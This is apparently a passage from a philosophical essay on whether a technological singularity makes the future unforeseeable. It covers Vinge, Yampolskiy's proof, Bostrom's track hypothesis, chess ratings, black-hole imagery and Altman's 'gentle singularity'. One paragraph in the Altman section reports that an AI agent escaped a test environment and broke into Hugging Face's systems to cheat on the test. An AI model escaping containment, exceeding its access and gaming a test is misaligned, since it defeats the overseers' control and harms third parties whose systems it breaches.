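4. A superintelligence would shape the world that follows the singularity.
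5. So nobody can predict anything about that world.

In Yudkowsky's account, the strong claim of the Event Horizon school is much the same argument, and it concludes that the future would be "absolutely unpredictable". In *Event Horizon Thesis*, steven0461 (2012) condenses the first half to the claim that a person who could always predict what a superintelligence would do would also be a superintelligence. Premise 2 is true by definition and premise 4 is plausible, so the argument depends on whether premise 1 is true and whether the conclusion follows.

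### Playing as well as Deep Blue

In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, which none of its programmers could have done. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI safety, uses Deep Blue to support premise 1. Anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. So in building a machine that played better than they did, the programmers gave up the ability to predict its exact moves.

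The entry adds two conditions. First, the game must be too complicated for perfect play. A ten-year-old can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence couldn't surpass her at it. Second, the person must get no help from a machine. A reader of the entry objected that people could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. They could, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one position a second would need more than 1,100 years to reproduce three minutes of its calculations. Someone with an exact copy of Deep Blue could get the answer in three minutes, even without knowing the rules of chess.

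Premise 1 is therefore plausible only for people who have to work out the mind's decisions unaided. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) reaches a related conclusion using game theory. A machine can't outperform a rational person at every game if the person has access to its strategy and the machine can't control or foresee the person's choices. Without that access, the machine may be superhuman. So how well people can predict a machine depends partly on whether they can inspect it, as well as on how clever they are.

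A predictor can also be much simpler than the thing it predicts. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studied programs that guess the next digit in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. He measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and counted a predictor as successful if it eventually stopped making mistakes. A sequence that starts with a million random digits and continues with zeros forever is very complex, but a tiny program that always guesses zero makes no mistakes after the first million digits.

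But no predictor succeeds with every sequence. For any predictor, Legg could construct a sequence that it gets wrong at every step, by running the predictor and writing down the opposite digit each time. This sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, so a program able to learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must be roughly that complex itself.

A complex program isn't necessarily intelligent, but Legg's results still suggest that premise 1 is most plausible if predicting a mind means being ready for anything it might do. A superintelligence that could simulate its forecasters and wanted to prove them wrong could use Legg's trick of doing the opposite of what they predict, but one that took no interest in them might do many things they expected.

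### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has tried to turn the first half of the argument into a formal result. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions a superintelligence will take to achieve its goals, even if people know the goals. His proof is short:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
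2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, which is a contradiction.

He doesn't say so, but the proof works only if the person makes the predictions without help and quickly enough to act on them. Suppose a superintelligence runs a hospital, posts next week's operating schedule on the door, and always keeps to it. A visitor who reads the schedule can predict hundreds of the superintelligence's decisions without knowing how to run a hospital.

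Even with those assumptions, the proof shows only that people can't predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. They might still predict most of them. Yampolskiy accepts this, writing that his result doesn't rule out statistical predictions that are better than chance, and he quotes Bostrom and Nielsen at length on what people might foresee. He also predicts that all sufficiently intelligent machines will converge on the same intermediate goals. He concludes that people can make AI safer but never completely safe. He later gave unpredictability a chapter in his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*.

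A more recent result shows how people can predict some of a machine's choices without matching its abilities. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an AI that chooses whatever it believes will work best. They assume that it has correct beliefs about the effects of its choices in the setting where people have observed it, and ask what observers can tell about its choices in a new setting.

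This example is like one of theirs, with invented numbers. A medical AI prescribes drug A or drug B to cure as many patients as possible. Observers want to know which it would prescribe to patients who also take a pill that keeps their blood pressure normal. Without the pill, 90 per cent of patients have normal blood pressure. A cures 80 per cent of these patients and B cures 30 per cent. Nobody knows what the AI believes the pill would do for the other 10 per cent. Even if it believes that A would cure none of them with the pill and B would cure them all, it expects A to cure 72 per cent of patients overall and B 37 per cent. So observers can be sure that it won't prescribe B.

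If only 40 per cent of ordinary patients had normal blood pressure, the same calculation would give 32 per cent for A and 72 per cent for B. The AI might then prescribe either, depending on beliefs that observers can't infer from its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues therefore give some support to both sides. Competence makes a machine easier to predict, because observers can rule out choices it would recognise as worse. But they can rule out fewer as the new setting becomes less like the old one, and a world after a singularity might be very unlike any in which people had observed the machine.

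### The goldfish and the butterfly

Vinge mostly supported the strong claim with analogies to animals. Max More's tribute *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024) quotes one from about 1997. If Mark Twain arrived by time machine, people could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but a goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". Vinge thought that progress after the singularity would leave people in the goldfish's position. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* quotes an earlier version, in which Twain could have predicted television but a dog never could.

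The two versions differ because the dog fails to predict something, whereas the goldfish fails to understand it even after it happens. Most football fans can understand a result they couldn't have predicted, so failing to predict something doesn't have to mean failing to understand it.

In his comment for the 1998 symposium, Hanson objected to the goldfish analogy. He denied that minds fall into a single ranking in which each creature is baffled by those well above it. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people can think abstractly and have a general language and several sciences of the mind. He thought that even a rather stupid computer could understand almost anything if someone explained it in enough detail, and that a group can often understand a subject too complex for one person.

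This is a good reply to the analogy, but it doesn't prove that people could understand a superintelligence. An explanation may be too long to be useful even if each step is simple. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. If a superintelligence justified a decision with an argument a thousand times as long, nobody would live long enough to read it. People could have a computer check the argument, as mathematicians did with Claude's proof, but then they would know it was valid without having followed it.

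Vinge had no decisive argument against Hanson, but he listed some reasons why his intuition still favoured the strong claim. He then apologised because several of them depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like. He could hardly avoid such assumptions, since anyone who argues that some feature of superhuman minds makes them unknowable is claiming to know about that feature.

Vinge had also begun to take seriously a superhuman mind that people could imagine fairly well. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a person's, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition because its unconscious parts would coordinate vast amounts of information. People already depend on unconscious abilities for much of their creativity. If Vinge was right, people might understand what such a mind wanted but not how it came up with its ideas.

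Prediction may not require understanding. Finney pointed out that insects don't understand people, but their instincts contain a rough model of a world with people in it. To a butterfly, a person is a large animal and therefore a possible threat. Since some people carry nets, the butterfly is often right to fly away. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived by living near people. Finney thought people might do as well with superhuman minds.

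The insects in Finney's comparison have good instincts because, over many generations, those with bad ones died. Dodos had not evolved alongside people, so they did not fear the sailors who landed on Mauritius in 1598, and within about a century they were extinct. Butterflies also fail to predict some of the human decisions that harm them most, such as ploughing up a meadow. The comparison shows that a lesser mind can predict some things about a greater one, but it gives us little reason to think that the lesser mind can predict whatever matters most to it.

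### Uncertain moves and certain results

Even if nobody can predict exactly what a superintelligence will do, people may still be able to predict something about the world after a singularity. People can often predict the result of a series of actions without being able to predict the actions. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this situation after Vinge. As a mind becomes more capable, people become less confident about what it will do next and more confident about the final outcome.

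Chess ratings make it possible to put numbers on this. Under the Elo system, a player whose rating is d points higher than his opponent's has an expected score of

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Rating lead | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 |

A club chess player might have a rating of 1,600, while the best players in the world have ratings of about 2,800. With that 1,200-point gap, the club player can expect to score about one point in a thousand games. He can't reliably predict the champion's moves, because if he could, he would play as well as the champion. But he can predict the result almost perfectly because the champion is so much better. He would find it easier to guess the moves of an opponent of his own strength, but the result would be a toss-up.

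Someone can predict that a champion will win without knowing how much better the champion is. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) argues that ratings based on results are a poor way to compare vastly unequal players. If one player always beats another, the results don't show whether he is twice as good or a million times as good. That makes ability hard to measure, but it doesn't prevent anyone from predicting the winner.

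The forecast of the result doesn't come from adding up forecasts of the moves. Arbital shows this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, a person assigns a probability to every legal move. (At the start of the game White has twenty, so someone with no idea could give each 5 per cent.) RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using those probabilities. The person is equally uncertain about what either program will do next, but she should expect a much harder game from Deep Blue. A move she thought unlikely is probably just bad if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the program has probably found something good that she missed.

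She knows that Deep Blue is trying to win and is good at it. Yudkowsky (2008) gives an everyday example in *Belief in Intelligence*. A friend drives him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at any junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He needs to know only that his friend wants him to catch his flight, drives competently and knows the city. One reader replied that this isn't mysterious, because thermostats are similar. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 °C can predict the temperature of the room next week, but not when the heating will come on.

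*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that people already face this kind of uncertainty whenever an AI system is better than they are at its task. But chess programs and thermostats have goals that people chose, and their powers are narrow. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over. People couldn't rely on any such boundary with a superintelligence, because it could act on the world as a whole. A forecast that it will get what it wants is also not very informative unless people know what that is.

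### What a superintelligence would want

Bostrom suggested in 1998 that people might be able to work out a superintelligence's goals, because they would be the ones to create it. His "track hypothesis" goes roughly like this:

1. Unless its creators make a serious mistake, a superintelligence will have the values they give it.
2. It will keep those values. (Bostrom thought it was wrong to assume that any being that is clever enough will rebel and choose a worthier purpose.)
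3. It will have the technology to make the world conform to its values.
4. There are only a few values that its creators are likely to choose.
5. So the world will probably follow one of a few tracks, each leading to a state that contains as much as possible of the chosen value.

For example, if the creators valued only pleasure, the machine would rearrange matter to produce as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom could also imagine a superintelligence that wanted to turn the universe into park benches, but he found it hard to see why anyone would build such a machine. If eight values were plausible and equally likely, a forecaster would have only three bits of uncertainty about which course the world would take.

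The hypothesis depends on some large assumptions. The creators might make the serious mistake that Bostrom set aside and not notice it. If several superintelligences had different values, they might bargain or fight, and the resulting world might not maximise anything. The number of plausible values also depends on who builds the first superintelligence, which is a question about politics and business. But even if the hypothesis is false, it counts against strong unforeseeability as long as learning a superintelligence's values would make some futures more likely than others. On Nielsen's definition, that would make the future somewhat predictable.

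Bostrom added that people who knew which value would win might still know little about the resulting world. If pleasure won, for example, they might be unable to calculate which arrangement of matter would produce the most of it, or to imagine how such extreme bliss would feel, even with a correct description of that world. He allowed that in this sense superhuman minds could be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish, but he thought that people could still usefully predict much of those minds' behaviour. Similarly, the club player knows that he will lose to the champion but not what the final position of the pieces will be.

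People can even make some predictions without knowing a mind's goals. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of finding a huge alien machine that contains superconducting cables. Engineers could guess that the cables were meant to carry electricity efficiently, even if they didn't know what the aliens used it for. Almost any ambitious goal requires energy and materials, so people can reasonably expect a superintelligence to try to get them. Bostrom's prediction that a superintelligence would spread through space is also more plausible because it doesn't depend on one particular goal.

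### Limits on every mind

Even a superintelligence would be subject to some limits. Besides the laws that forbid certain machines, chaos, the tendency of small errors to grow very quickly, limits forecasting. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* illustrates this with a simple rule: square a number, subtract 1.9, and repeat. Starting from 0.5, the rule gives −1.65, then about 0.82, and never settles into a pattern. Someone who knows the starting number to within one ten-billionth can forecast about 49 steps. If she measures it a million times more accurately, she can forecast only about 74.

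AI Impacts applies the same reasoning to pinball. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk on the table. After twelve bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk. People can therefore predict that no superintelligence will be able to forecast a ball's path over its next thirty bounces.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* concludes that superintelligent machines might be only slightly better than people at predicting the future and planning for it. That doesn't follow, because a mind can often control what it can't forecast. A good pinball player can't predict the ball's path, but she keeps it in play by reacting with the flippers. Similarly, a superintelligence might be unable to forecast the weather a month ahead but still be very good at getting what it wanted whatever the weather. Many intellectual tasks,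 such as proving theorems, don't involve forecasting chaotic systems.

The argument from superior intelligence therefore supports weak but not strong unforeseeability. A forecaster can say, without contradicting herself, that a superintelligence will probably achieve its goals, that it won't do anything physically impossible, and that its design and past behaviour give some evidence of its goals. She can't predict its methods or describe the inventions it will need.

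That ignorance matters more outside chess, where the way a goal is reached can cause harm. Yampolskiy points out that there are infinitely many ways to bring about any desirable state of the world, and most have bad side effects. For example, a passenger may be sure that his friend will get him to the airport on time without knowing whether she will run a red light on the way.

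## Whether a singularity can be gradual, keep receding, or be noticed from inside

If superhuman minds make the future harder to foresee, there should be a time when it becomes harder. Several critics deny this, saying that the limit of foresight moves forward as people do, so nobody ever reaches it. Some leaders of the AI industry say instead that the singularity is beginning or has already begun, and one of them calls it gentle. Both sides use black-hole imagery and often confuse two parts of a black hole.

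### The centre and the horizon

The singularity of a black hole is at its centre, where general relativity stops being reliable. The event horizon is a surface around the centre. Nothing that crosses it can come out, not even light, so people outside can't see inside. But general relativity still works at the horizon, and physicists can calculate what would happen to someone who crossed it.

A black hole's horizon can be a long way from its centre. The black hole in the galaxy M87 has about 6.5 billion times the mass of the sun. An astronaut who fell into it from far away would cross the horizon about twelve hours before she reached the centre. According to general relativity, she would feel nothing unusual as she crossed, and no instrument in her cabin would register the moment. But she could no longer turn back, and near the centre gravity would pull her apart.

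Vinge compared his singularity to the centre of a black hole, but he added that nobody can see into it, and the horizon is what hides the centre. Kevin Kelly treated the two as the same thing. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, he used "singularity" for a threshold from beyond which no information can escape, which is the horizon. Tyler complained in *The Singularity is Nonsense* that several published definitions also confuse a horizon that people can't see past with a place where things break down.

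In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) told Kelly that the metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole and had nothing to do with infinity. He wrongly thought that matter at the horizon must be very dense. There need be no matter there, and the black hole in M87, averaged over the space inside its horizon, is less dense than air. But he made a good point that people can work out what it is like inside a horizon without seeing it, and he thought they could likewise "make meaningful statements about the world after the historical singularity".

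Observation fails at a black hole's horizon, but theory still works there and breaks down at the centre. The horizon is therefore a poor image for the failure of forecasting, because forecasters can never observe the future and always depend on theory. Vinge claimed that their theories would fail, so the centre is the image he needed. The horizon is a better image for a point of no return, especially one that people might pass without noticing.

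### A limit that moves with the observer

An ordinary horizon at sea behaves differently from both. Someone standing on a beach can see about five kilometres out. If she sails towards the horizon, it stays five kilometres ahead of her, and no buoy marks its position. Critics have argued that the limit of prediction is a horizon of this kind:

1. The singularity is the point beyond which people can't usefully predict.
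2. As people move forward in time, that point moves forward with them.
3. So people never reach it.
4. So it isn't an event in history.

Alexander Chislenko, one of the commentators in Hanson's 1998 symposium, accepted much of this. He preferred the term "concept horizon" to "singularity" because it implies an observer, many possible points of entry and an "ever-elusive position". Hanson saw no sharp horizon and thought our view of the future fades into a fog of possibilities, as it always has.

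Tyler used the same observation as an objection. The prediction horizon, he wrote, "seems to recede as we approach it", so it doesn't correspond to any particular event. He expected it to recede faster than people approach it, because better data, models and computers improve forecasts more than the world's growing complexity worsens them. He also pointed out that there are many horizons, because some things can't be predicted a few seconds ahead while others can be predicted billions of years ahead.

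The computer scientist Nick Szabo said that if a singularity is defined as a point past which nobody can predict, the stock market is a rolling singularity that never stops, and so is most of the weather. A reader answered that markets are predictable in some ways, such as their tendency to rise over the long run. That is true, but Szabo's example is still a problem for definitions based on a short forecasting range, because investors have never been able to reliably predict tomorrow's share prices and nobody considers that a singularity.

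In Kelly's version of the objection, exponential growth on an ordinary chart seems to turn vertical near the right-hand edge, wherever that edge is. If output doubles every ten years, half of all the growth on a hundred-year chart occurs in the last ten years, whether the chart ends in 1800 or in 2026. Anyone who drew such a chart in 1800 could have concluded that the singularity was happening then. Kelly called the singularity "a traveling mirage that moves along with us", always near and therefore meaningless.

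This is a good objection to identifying the singularity with the steep part of an exponential curve. It doesn't apply to hyperbolic growth, which has the same singular date no matter when the chart is drawn. But Kurzweil replied that equal steps on a curve can have unequal effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in a few years, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. When the network later grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, the curve looked the same, but the consequences were enormous.

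A fixed threshold outside the curve can single out one moment on it. Suppose flood water in a cellar is one centimetre deep and doubles in depth every hour. A chart of the depth looks equally alarming at any hour, but if the electric sockets are 32 centimetres above the floor, the water reaches them after five hours. The ability of the best human minds could be a threshold of this kind. Machines would pass it at some particular time, even if their progress followed a curve with no special points, so Kelly's argument doesn't apply to a singularity defined in that way.

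### From thirty years to three

A singularity defined by the failure of prediction needs a different defence. The best one is that the horizon of prediction can get closer instead of always receding as we advance. A driver in light fog can see 200 metres ahead, and that limit moves with him. But if there is thick fog on a bridge ahead, he eventually drives into it and can see only 20 metres. He has reached the thick fog, even though he could always see some of the road in front of him.

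Suppose a forecaster works from a fixed list of questions about jobs, prices and family life. Using a fixed list addresses Tyler's point that different things have different horizons. Her range is how many years ahead she can get at least 70 per cent of the answers right. It is normally thirty years, but from 2070 machines will change the world so quickly that nobody can reach that score more than three years ahead. The table compares her with a forecaster in a world where this never happens.

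| Year | Limit of foresight without a singularity | Range with a singularity in 2070 | Limit of foresight with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 2070 | 30 years | 2070 |
| 2050 | 2080 | 20 years | 2070 |
| 2060 | 2090 | 10 years | 2070 |
| 2067 | 2097 | 3 years | 2070 |
| 2080 | 2110 | 3 years | 2083 |

Without a singularity, the limit moves forward by a year every year, as the objection assumes. With a singularity, the limit stays at 2070 for 27 years while people approach it, then moves forward again, staying only three years ahead of them. A historian could date this change, so people do reach something, and premise 2 is false in this case.

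The range could fall from thirty years to three much faster than that only if something surprised the forecaster. A good forecast for 2060 that she made in 2040 is normally still good in 2043, and she only has to look it up. But suppose a laboratory unexpectedly unveils superhuman machines in 2043, and she realises she can't trust any of her forecasts for the years after 2046. The range she thinks she has then drops from thirty years to three within three years. If she had known in 2040 that this was coming, she wouldn't have trusted those forecasts then either.

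So people who expect a singularity would experience it differently from people who don't. The first group has a more or less definite date in mind after which they can't predict events, and that date gets closer. The second group loses its foresight all at once. Szabo thought that earlier upheavals, such as the spread of literacy after the 1440s, were of the second kind, and called them "unpredictably unpredictable, not predictably unpredictable". Believers in the singularity claim that this time people can tell well in advance that they will lose the ability to predict.

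The idea of a limit to forecasting that stops receding is coherent, though none of this proves that such a limit exists. Tyler may be right that forecasting will keep improving, in which case no singularity of this kind will happen. But that is a prediction about data, computers and the speed of change, and it could be false.

### Noticing it from inside

Kelly also argued that people inside such a transition can't perceive it. From the point of view of a single neuron, he wrote, the growth from a few neurons to an alert mind would look slow and continuous, and the break would be visible only afterwards, from the new level. He thought that language and writing had been singularities of a sort, and that nobody noticed this while acquiring them. He illustrated the point with a friend's story in which a caveman by a fire suddenly announces that they are all talking, and the others don't understand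 what he means.

One of the cavemen in the joke does notice, though he notices late because he needs words to say that people have begun to use words. That difficulty is peculiar to language. People had the idea of a machine cleverer than themselves long before anyone could build one, so they don't need such a machine to exist before they can think of it.

People might also be slow to notice for a more ordinary reason: they can't check a forecast against results until its date arrives. If the forecaster's range falls to three years in 2043 and nobody tells her why, her forecasts for 2050 will look as good as ever until 2050. People could notice sooner by reasoning from the cause, as she did when the laboratory unveiled its machines, but then they depend on a theory about what such machines will do.

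Identifying a singularity in hindsight is also difficult, because too many changes qualify. *Singularity*, an entry in an encyclopedia of science fiction, reports the suggestion that earlier generations could not have predicted today's life of mobile phones and constant information, so some version of the singularity has already happened. By that standard it has happened many times, since hardly anyone in 1900 could have described life in 1960.

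### Past the horizon, in the singularity, or on its eve

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has announced the singularity at least three times, and his announcements place people at three different points relative to it. *The Gentle Singularity*, which he published in June 2025, begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." On 25 July 2026 he told the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on another podcast, released on 6 December 2026, he agreed with people in San Francisco who think that "we are on the eve of the singularity".

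The first and third are compatible if he takes the image from physics seriously. The astronaut falling into M87 is past the event horizon but still on the eve of the singularity for about twelve hours. But if people were in the singularity in July, they can't still have been on the eve of it in December. The "like" in the July remark suggests that he wasn't choosing his words very carefully.

Hassabis used an even looser image in May, when he said that people were standing in the foothills of the singularity, according to IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026), a Chinese report on the July remark. The image suits a gradual change, because nobody can say exactly where a mountain starts. According to the same report, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity as largely speculation.

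The July remark came a few days after an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on the test. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Elon Musk also declared "We are in the Singularity" in response to a post about this and other advances. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, disagreed. In his view, a singularity would require AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, whereas these models were trying to complete a task people had given them. OpenAI was also able to shut them down.

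Jackson describes the incident fairly, but he adds a requirement that Good's argument doesn't need. Good's ultraintelligent machine could be perfectly obedient, and Good hoped it would be. A machine that designed better machines whenever asked would be enough to start Good's intelligence explosion.

### Whether AI already improves AI

Riemer and Peter made an objection that bears more directly on Good's argument. They wrote that the singularity requires a system that repeatedly improves itself, and that present systems can't do this. Once a company has trained a language model, the numbers that determine its behaviour stay fixed while people use it. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the experience. To make a better one, people have to start another training run, with new data and tens of thousands of specialised chips. Riemer and Peter accepted that models help to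 generate training data and write code for the systems around them, but said they always do so as part of a process that people have started.

The point about fixed numbers is correct but matters less than it seems to, because Good's argument requires machines that can design their successors, not machines that rewrite themselves while running. A lathe doesn't change while it cuts the parts for a more accurate lathe, yet engineers have used lathes to make better lathes for two centuries.

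The point about who sets the process going is stronger, but it also has limits. A person who presses a button to start a month of research hasn't done the research. In 2025 Altman wrote that existing tools were already helping people create better AI systems, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and in the same month Fortune (2025) reported that AI had begun to modify and improve its own code. Since then Claude has supplied the central idea in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A system that can do that could probably contribute more than routine chores to the design of its successor.

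However, Altman himself supports Riemer and Peter on the main fact, since in December 2026 he still spoke of full self-improvement as something people might start in the future. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' is near*, quotes him as saying that he was not very confident that people could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) without anything going wrong for them. If the singularity means machines improving themselves without people, it had not begun in July or, according to Altman, in December. If it means machines and people improving machines together, faster and faster, it may have begun years ago, and then it is hard to say why July 2026 was "the moment".

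### What can be said for a gentle singularity

The phrase "gentle singularity" sounds contradictory, like "gentle explosion". Altman used it to mean that the singularity "happens bit by bit". In his example, people are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel, and then take the novel for granted too. He expected living through the change to feel "impressive but manageable", and he expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes.

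In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this much too comfortable. He pointed out that people loved their families and swam in lakes in 1000 BC, so the forecast amounts to little more than saying that people in the 2030s will be alive. He also thought Altman was drawing the wrong lesson from how normal life still felt, since the world would become strange only once a superintelligence was built, not when people were close to building one. If the takeoff had really started, he would call the present "the calm before the storm". He added that people can adapt to a great deal, but not to things that kill them or leave them unable to compete.

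His objection is that a gentle singularity is unlikely, not that it is impossible. The event horizon fits his view at least as well as it fits Altman's. The astronaut's crossing is gentle, and an hour later she could truthfully report that it was much less weird than she had expected.

The case for a gradual singularity is stronger than the case for a gentle one. Tyler argued that machines will overtake people gradually because people differ so much in ability, and because machines are far ahead at some tasks and behind at others. Riemer and Peter's own claim that there is no single scale of intelligence supports the same conclusion, since machines would probably pass people on different scales in different years. Kelly added that people who expect an instant singularity confuse intelligence with work, because even a very intelligent machine would have to run experiments, some of which take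 years.

Kurzweil belongs on this side too, although Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts his "unmistakable break" with Altman's slow change. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil agreed that the singularity is "not a discrete event". In *Reinventing humanity*, under a heading about how people will know that it has come, he wrote that three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, would bring it about, and that the first was already in its early stages.

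A change can be gradual and still be real. Evening turns into night at no precise second, yet midnight is clearly night. The weakness of the gradual reading is that it makes a singularity very easy to announce. During a long dusk, two people can disagree about whether night has fallen even if both are right about how dark it is.

### The phrase under each definition

Whether "gentle singularity" contradicts itself depends on what "singularity" means. In the mathematical sense, the phrase comes close to a contradiction, because Altman wrote that progress is "one smooth curve", and a curve that is smooth everywhere has no singular points by definition.

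If the singularity is the part of history where progress looks almost vertical, the idea is consistent but not very informative. Altman correctly observed that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". A quantity that doubles every year will be about a thousand times its present size in ten years, and was about a thousandth of it ten years ago. But this is Kelly's argument against the singularity. If the curve always looks like that, it looked like that in 1800, so Altman's smooth curve is no reason to say that the singularity is happening now.

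If the singularity is the arrival of superhuman machines, or Kurzweil's period of rapid change, the definition allows it to be gentle. The machines could arrive slowly and be harmless, but a slow arrival could also end very badly.

If a singularity is strongly unforeseeable, it might still turn out to be gentle, but nobody could know that in advance, so a forecaster who promised a gentle one would undermine his own claim. Weak unforeseeability allows the promise, provided he has some reason for it.

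### Making forecasts from inside

Altman continues to make forecasts alongside his announcements. According to Stanciuc, he said in the December interview that the next generation of AI models might make space elevators or nanobots possible, and that their order would probably be "very unpredictable", but that "the trend seems certain". Sanders reports that Altman expected the common cold to disappear and daily life to become far better. Altman also said that he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029.

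Most of this is consistent with weak unforeseeability, which allows people to foresee a trend without foreseeing the order of events within it. Altman's forecasting range also seems to have shortened. In June 2025 he offered forecasts for 2026, 2027 and 2030, but found 2035 "hard to even imagine". Eighteen months later he gave up at 2029. One man's remarks on two occasions are thin evidence, but people should find their range shrinking if they are approaching a singularity.

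Altman's event horizon metaphor fits his position less well. An astronaut inside the horizon can't avoid the centre, however she fires her engines. Yet in December Altman called for limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself, and he wanted AI to stay close enough to human intelligence that people could "still understand and make good predictions about the future". People haven't passed a point of no return if they can still choose how far to go, and they aren't yet inside a singularity in Vinge's sense if they can still make good predictions.

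His best forecast is the hardest to reconcile with the strong claim. In June 2025 he wrote that 2026 would likely bring AI systems able to "figure out novel insights". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026, four months after he had said that people were in the singularity. If he was right in July, then he had correctly foreseen, a year earlier, one of the most important things that would happen during the singularity.

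## Whether one can plan for or welcome what cannot be foreseen

People who expect a singularity often want something done about it, such as more safety research, a treaty or a slower pace. Many are also confident that it will be wonderful or terrible. If the singularity is strongly unforeseeable, it is hard to see what could justify any of this, because these three claims conflict:

- (a) Nobody can foresee anything about the period after the singularity.
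- (b) People can choose what they do now for its effects on that period.
- (c) They should do so.

To choose an act for its effects, a person needs some reason to expect those effects. If (a) is true, nobody has such a reason, so (b) is false. Then (c) is false too, since nobody is obliged to do the impossible. Similarly, a doctor who says that nobody has any idea what a certain pill does has no basis for telling his patient to take two a day.

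A person who believes (a) can avoid the conflict by not giving advice. But Bostrom wrote in 1998 that anyone convinced of such scepticism would lack any reason to steer the singularity towards a good outcome. This makes (a) unwelcome, but it doesn't make it false, since we may have no way of finding out something we badly need to know.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who also took part in the 1998 symposium, thought the most dangerous version of the singularity was the one in which people turn into something completely different and unknowable. He complained that it was dangerous because many conversations about it end when someone says that "we cannot predict anything", just as believers end theirs by appealing to the will of God. He added that it makes people feel helpless.

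Ending an inquiry is sometimes right. Mathematicians stopped looking for a way to trisect every angle with ruler and compass after Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that there isn't one. But nobody has proved (a), and people who stop looking because they accept it won't find out what they could have foreseen.

### Thinking in scenarios

Vinge answered that he thinks about the future in scenarios, which don't have to agree with one another. In his replies to the symposium, he said that playing with plausible scenarios can show people which symptoms to watch for and which strategies are safest.

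One of his scenarios was a future without a singularity, in which software can't keep up with hardware. A program's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of the computer's power, so each tenfold improvement in the machine adds the same amount of effectiveness. He admitted that he hadn't said how to measure effectiveness. He suggested watching programmers' methods for signs of this future. He would bet on stagnation if those methods stayed deterministic, but he thought a singularity was likely if programmers turned to less predictable, biological methods for very powerful machines.

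Programmers have since done the second. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, calls AI "more grown than made" in a lecture published as *Import AI 458*. So Vinge's scenarios did describe what to look for, but the symptom belongs to the years before a singularity, and (a) doesn't cover those years.

Finding the safest strategy is harder to reconcile with (a). A camper who doesn't know whether the night will be wet, windy or clear, or how likely each is, can still decide to pack a tent, because it helps in the first two cases and does little harm in the third. But she needs to know what a tent does in each case, and she needs some reason to think she hasn't overlooked a kind of weather in which a tent would be a disaster. If (a) is true, people have no such knowledge about the world after the singularity.

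Vinge's remark that speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death" applied only to a soft take-off, or slow transition. That seems odd, because he thought this would be much safer than a fast one. Presumably he meant that people would have time to act on their guesses, see what happened and guess again. He hoped for a slow transition but expected a very fast one, in which people would have to get everything right beforehand.

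### How little foresight a plan needs

The simplest way to remove the conflict is to weaken (a) very slightly. Suppose a forecaster thinks that Good's two outcomes, utopia and the extermination of the human race, are equally likely, so she has one bit of uncertainty. She then learns that a safety measure would raise the chance of utopia from 50 to 51 per cent. If people adopt it, her uncertainty will fall only to 0.9997 bits. But with eight billion people alive, the extra percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, which is an excellent reason to adopt the measure.

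She can therefore know what to do while knowing almost nothing about what will happen. But she needs some evidence that the measure makes things better. If it were as likely to lower the chance of utopia by a point as to raise it by a point, she would have no reason to prefer it.

### Acting on the approach

A person who wants to keep (a) could instead give up on influencing the later period and act only on the years before it. Vinge described a danger that could arise in those years, when two countries race to build a military superintelligence and each believes that the first to succeed will win for good. They spy on each other with ever better technology and take very big risks in the last hours. He thought this "might be a real extinction event".

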